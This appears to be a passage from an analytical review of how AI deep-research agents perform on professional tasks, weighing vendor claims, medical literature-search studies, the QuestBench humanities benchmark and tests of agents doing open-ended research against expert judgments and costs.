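A recruitment firm deciding whether to buy an agent that scores 78.5 also considers its price. An agent reaches *technology-market fit* when its quality and cost together are acceptable to buyers. Chen and colleagues show this on a chart with quality on one axis and cost on the other. One region contains the combinations buyers would accept, and is bounded partly by the cost of human labor. Another contains the combinations current agents can deliver. An agent has a market where the two regions overlap.

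Suppose a headhunter costs $60 an hour and needs 40 minutes for a task, so the task costs $40. If an agent does it for $1 and the headhunter takes 10 minutes to check the result, the total is $11 and the firm saves $29. If checking takes the full 40 minutes, the total is $41 and the firm has no reason to buy the agent's work. Longer agent runs can raise quality, but they cost more and make the buyer wait.

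HSG estimates the value of each task from the time an expert needs and the expert's pay, and sets a target for quality and cost. Unlike most benchmark makers, HSG stops making a task harder once an agent reaches the target. The firm expects most professions to go through three stages. At first, agents are only experimental tools. Then they take over routine work while people do the harder parts. Finally, experts spend their time setting standards and training specialized agents.

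So far, this is a plan for measuring usefulness. The first results for the two professional tests include neither the products' costs nor scores for human headhunters, so nobody can tell from them whether any product had reached technology-market fit.

### What the makers measured with experts

At launch, OpenAI used examples to illustrate its claim about hours of work saved. One, a chemist's question about how glassy polymers absorb gas mixtures, is labeled "Time saved on task: 4 hours."

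The launch page also charted how often the system passed OpenAI's expert-level tasks. The Decoder's *OpenAI's Deep Research aims to compress hours of online research into minutes* (2025) reports from these charts that the system passed almost 20% of the tasks with low economic value and about 9% of those with high value. It passed over 20% of the tasks that would take a person one to three hours, and 13% to 14% of longer ones.

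The hours saved depend on these pass rates. Suppose a task takes a person three hours, the agent succeeds 20% of the time, and the user spends half an hour checking each report. The average saving is 0.20 × 3 − 0.5 = 0.1 hours, or six minutes. At a pass rate of 50%, it would be an hour. This calculation somewhat underestimates the savings, since a failed report may still contain useful sources.

OpenAI chose the tasks but did not publish how many there were, how many experts took part, or what counted as a pass. It reported that the pass rate rose when the system could make more tool calls, and that a task's economic value predicted the result better than the number of hours the task would take a person.

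In April 2025, Google tested its Deep Research product on a newer model. According to Google's *Deep Research is now available on Gemini 2.5 Pro Experimental*, raters preferred its reports to those of other leading providers by more than two to one. 9to5Google's *Deep Research powered by Gemini 2.5 Pro (experimental) now available* names OpenAI's deep research as the rival and lists instruction-following and comprehensiveness among the criteria. Google's announcement doesn't give the number of raters or the source of the questions. A preference for one report over another also doesn't show that either was accurate enough to use.

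The article *These experts were stunned by OpenAI Deep Research* (Lee, 2025) quotes an antitrust lawyer who had tried the product as saying, "I would use this model professionally." Such testimony shows that the reports can impress a specialist, but not how often they contain errors.

### Independent tests against human literature reviews

Most independent studies come from medicine, where researchers often write *systematic reviews*. For these reviews, they try to find every study that meets fixed criteria, so missing one can change the conclusion.

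In *Comparing Manual and ChatGPT Deep Research on Systematic Search and Selection*, Bencze, Sokolowski and colleagues (2025) searched for articles on AI in dental implant treatment both manually and with ChatGPT's deep research on May 6, 2025. Two reviewers searched PubMed, the main database of medical papers, found 124 articles and selected 23. Given the same keywords and criteria, ChatGPT, which the study lists as version 4.1, reported 114 articles and selected 13. Eleven of these were among the reviewers' 23, and the other two did not exist.

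The agent needed 19 minutes, while the two reviewers needed 13 and 15 hours. It found 11 of the 23 relevant papers, a *sensitivity* of 47.8%. The study also reports an accuracy of 88.7%, but 101 of the 124 articles were irrelevant, so an agent that selected nothing would have been 81% accurate.

The sensitivity may be lower, since the study's discussion of individual topics lists 17 missed papers rather than 12. The estimate is also based on one search by one person, and it treats the reviewers' selection as perfect. Bencze and colleagues conclude that the tool can support a manual search but not replace it.

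Earlier AI tools did worse. *Generative artificial intelligence use in evidence synthesis*, a 2025 systematic review, covers three studies in which such tools found 4% to 32% of the relevant papers. In one of these studies, designing a search took 5 to 57 minutes with AI and 644 minutes without it.

ChatGPT fared better in a newer study, *Comparative evaluation of artificial intelligence–assisted literature search tools*, published in July 2026. It compared ChatGPT-5 with PubMed and three specialized AI search tools on four topics in cardiology. Three heart specialists rated the references without knowing which tool had found them, and judged 90% of ChatGPT-5's references relevant. ChatGPT-5 also found 60% of the papers that the specialists considered most important, more than any other tool. Scite found the fewest, at 10%. The wording of the prompt made no significant difference.

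When the researchers counted only clinical studies, ChatGPT-5 and published systematic reviews had 42% of their references in common. The researchers describe the two as complementary. A relevance of 90% is excellent for someone who needs a handful of good papers, but the low overlap means that neither list alone is enough for someone who needs all of them. ChatGPT-5 also invented citations when the researchers asked for long lists. The study tested literature searching, not report writing.

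### Agents as authors of reviews

Other medical researchers asked agents to write the whole review. In *Exploring the Dilemma of AI Use in Medical Research and Knowledge Synthesis*, Ong, Merle and colleagues (2025) chose their own specialty, the use of eye measurements to detect disease elsewhere in the body. In February and March 2025, they tested the deep research tools from Google, Perplexity and OpenAI, and the general agent Manus. The tools did not consistently include the papers the researchers considered most important, so the researchers added a list of essential papers to the prompt, which a user new to a field could not do.

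*Deep Research Agents* (Wong, Ong and colleagues, 2026) summarizes that experiment and several others. OpenAI's draft was the best of those on eye measurements, and nonexperts could hardly tell it from a review written by a person. But it described trials that never took place and misstated regulatory approvals. These errors looked harmless to nonexperts, who are the most likely to rely on such a report.

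The other studies in their summary each cover a single topic:

| Field | Task | Systems | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearsightedness | Repeat a published systematic review with a statistical analysis | OpenAI, Perplexity, Gemini and Manus | OpenAI and Perplexity could identify eligible studies, but no system could carry out the analysis |
| Radiology | Find and screen papers for a systematic review | OpenAI and Gemini | High precision, moderate recall |
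| Dermatology | Write a literature review | Five deep research models | OpenAI had the most accurate references, but more than half of its cited statements contained an error |
| Knee surgery | Answer patients' common questions | OpenAI and DeepSeek R1 | OpenAI was more complete (4.0 against 3.2) but harder to read (US school grade 14.2 against 8.9) |
| Sarcoidosis, an inflammatory disease | Answer patients' common questions | 11 chatbots, some in deep research mode | Deep research modes scored highest for quality but wrote at college level |

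The agents were fast and often good at collecting material, but much less dependable at analyzing it or stating exactly what a paper found. Wong and colleagues argue that the time saved comes mainly from the early stages of a review, because an expert still has to check the result. They found little evidence from real clinical use. Some of them also worked on two of the studies they summarize, those on eye measurements and nearsightedness.

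*DeepER-Med*, a paper from April 2026, describes the real-world performance of these systems as insufficiently examined. *Automation of Living Clinical Practice Guideline Development*, from October 2026, reviews ways of keeping medical guidelines up to date. It concludes that language models can write search queries but cannot yet search or screen papers reliably enough on their own for systematic reviews.

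In *Comparing AI chat tools and PubMed for medical literature searches*, published in October 2026, 13 health sciences librarians, whose job includes judging searches, compared six free chat tools with PubMed. The librarians came from ten institutions in Massachusetts. Between four and seven of them tested each tool, and they recorded the tool versions inconsistently. The study does not show how well a paid deep research agent would do the same work.

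### QuestBench: questions from students' own fields

Law, history and literature have received much less attention than medicine. *Teaching AI Through Benchmark Construction* (2026) introduces QuestBench, a set of 256 questions in the humanities and social sciences that 85 undergraduates at Peking University wrote for a course. The questions are in Chinese, and each has a short answer that an agent can find in public sources in any language. Other people checked the answers, then the grading criteria, and then whether a shortcut could lead to the answer.

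One question concerns a meeting between the American reporter John Scali and a Soviet intelligence officer, Aleksandr Fomin, on October 26, 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis. The agent must give the document number of the meeting's record in the US government's published diplomatic papers. Models often found the right volume but wrongly picked a neighboring document about the same two men.

A grader gives each answer up to 100 points, and 60 is a pass. All 13 systems had the same search and page-reading tools. The table shows the top four and the weakest.

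| Model | Mean score | Pass rate | Tool calls per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 67.12 | 57.58% | 41 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 57.79 | 52.94% | 42 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 43.07 | 31.82% | 18 |
| GLM 5.1 | 42.30 | 35.14% | 62 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 14.58 | 7.81% | 25 |

The newer systems probably answered only part of the 256-question set, and not all the same part. GPT-5.5's leading pass rate of 57.58% matches 19 passes out of 33, but no whole number of passes out of 256. Claude's rate matches 18 out of 34, and DeepSeek-V3.2's matches 20 out of 256. If GPT-5.5 answered 33 questions, its margin of error is about 17 points either way, which is far more than its lead over Claude.

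Another reason the scores are low is that the team used a model with web search to filter out easy questions. The scores show that 2026 models fail on some hard questions from real disciplines, but not how often a typical history student would get a wrong answer from these models.

An annotator read 1,457 failed answers from four of the older models. In 32.8% the model had not found the information, and in 24.8% it had guessed from incomplete evidence. Another 17.2% were incomplete or missed the exact point of the question. On one law question, models identified the right legal concept and article number but got the name of the crime wrong, an error that someone without legal training would probably have missed.

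### Desk research and running experiments

All the work described so far is desk research, which means finding and combining what other people have published. Scientists also produce new evidence, and an agent that does desk research well will not necessarily do this well.

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on the research questions of two unpublished AI papers. Each question went to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8, which had six days, $3,000 of model use and access to processors for experiments. The researchers who wrote the original papers graded the results as they would conference submissions and rejected both, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6.

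The agents did all the engineering, including debugging machines and running hundreds of experiments, and their literature reviews impressed the original authors. But the agents dropped promising ideas after small, weak tests, and answered criticism by adding caveats instead of changing direction. One planned about 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. Their finished papers included little of what they had read, with 16 and 36 references compared with 52 and 69 in the originals.

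The study covers only two questions, and the graders knew that an AI had written the papers. GPT-5.6 Sol failed in similar ways when the test was repeated on one question in a different scaffold.

### Whether benchmark scores predict expert opinion

Several benchmark teams have compared their automatic grades with human ones, as Du and colleagues did for DeepResearch Bench. Huang and colleagues had three people rate 72 reports from six agents from 1 to 10 for breadth, depth and overall quality, and compared these ratings with the DRBench Pro scores. *DeepResearch Arena* (2025), a test based on research seminars, also used three annotators per answer.

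*DEER* (2025), a benchmark for expert reports, assigned two specialists to each of 45 reports, with three reports on each of 15 tasks. The team calculated a rank correlation within each task and averaged the results. With three reports and no ties, that correlation can only be 1, 0.5, −0.5 or −1, so the result for any one task is very rough.

These comparisons test whether a program grades a report as an expert would, not whether a system that scores well on a benchmark also produces work that professionals can use. For GAIA and xbench-DeepSearch, no published study appears to have tested the latter by comparing systems' scores with experts' ratings of the systems' reports on the experts' own questions. The closest is the comparison of xbench's rankings above, which covers few products and uses an LLM judge instead of experts.

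A study of the correlation between benchmark scores and expert ratings would need more systems than any of these teams rated. If the true correlation were 0.5, researchers would need about 29 systems to have an 80% chance of detecting it. They would also have to test all the systems within a few weeks, before the companies changed the models.
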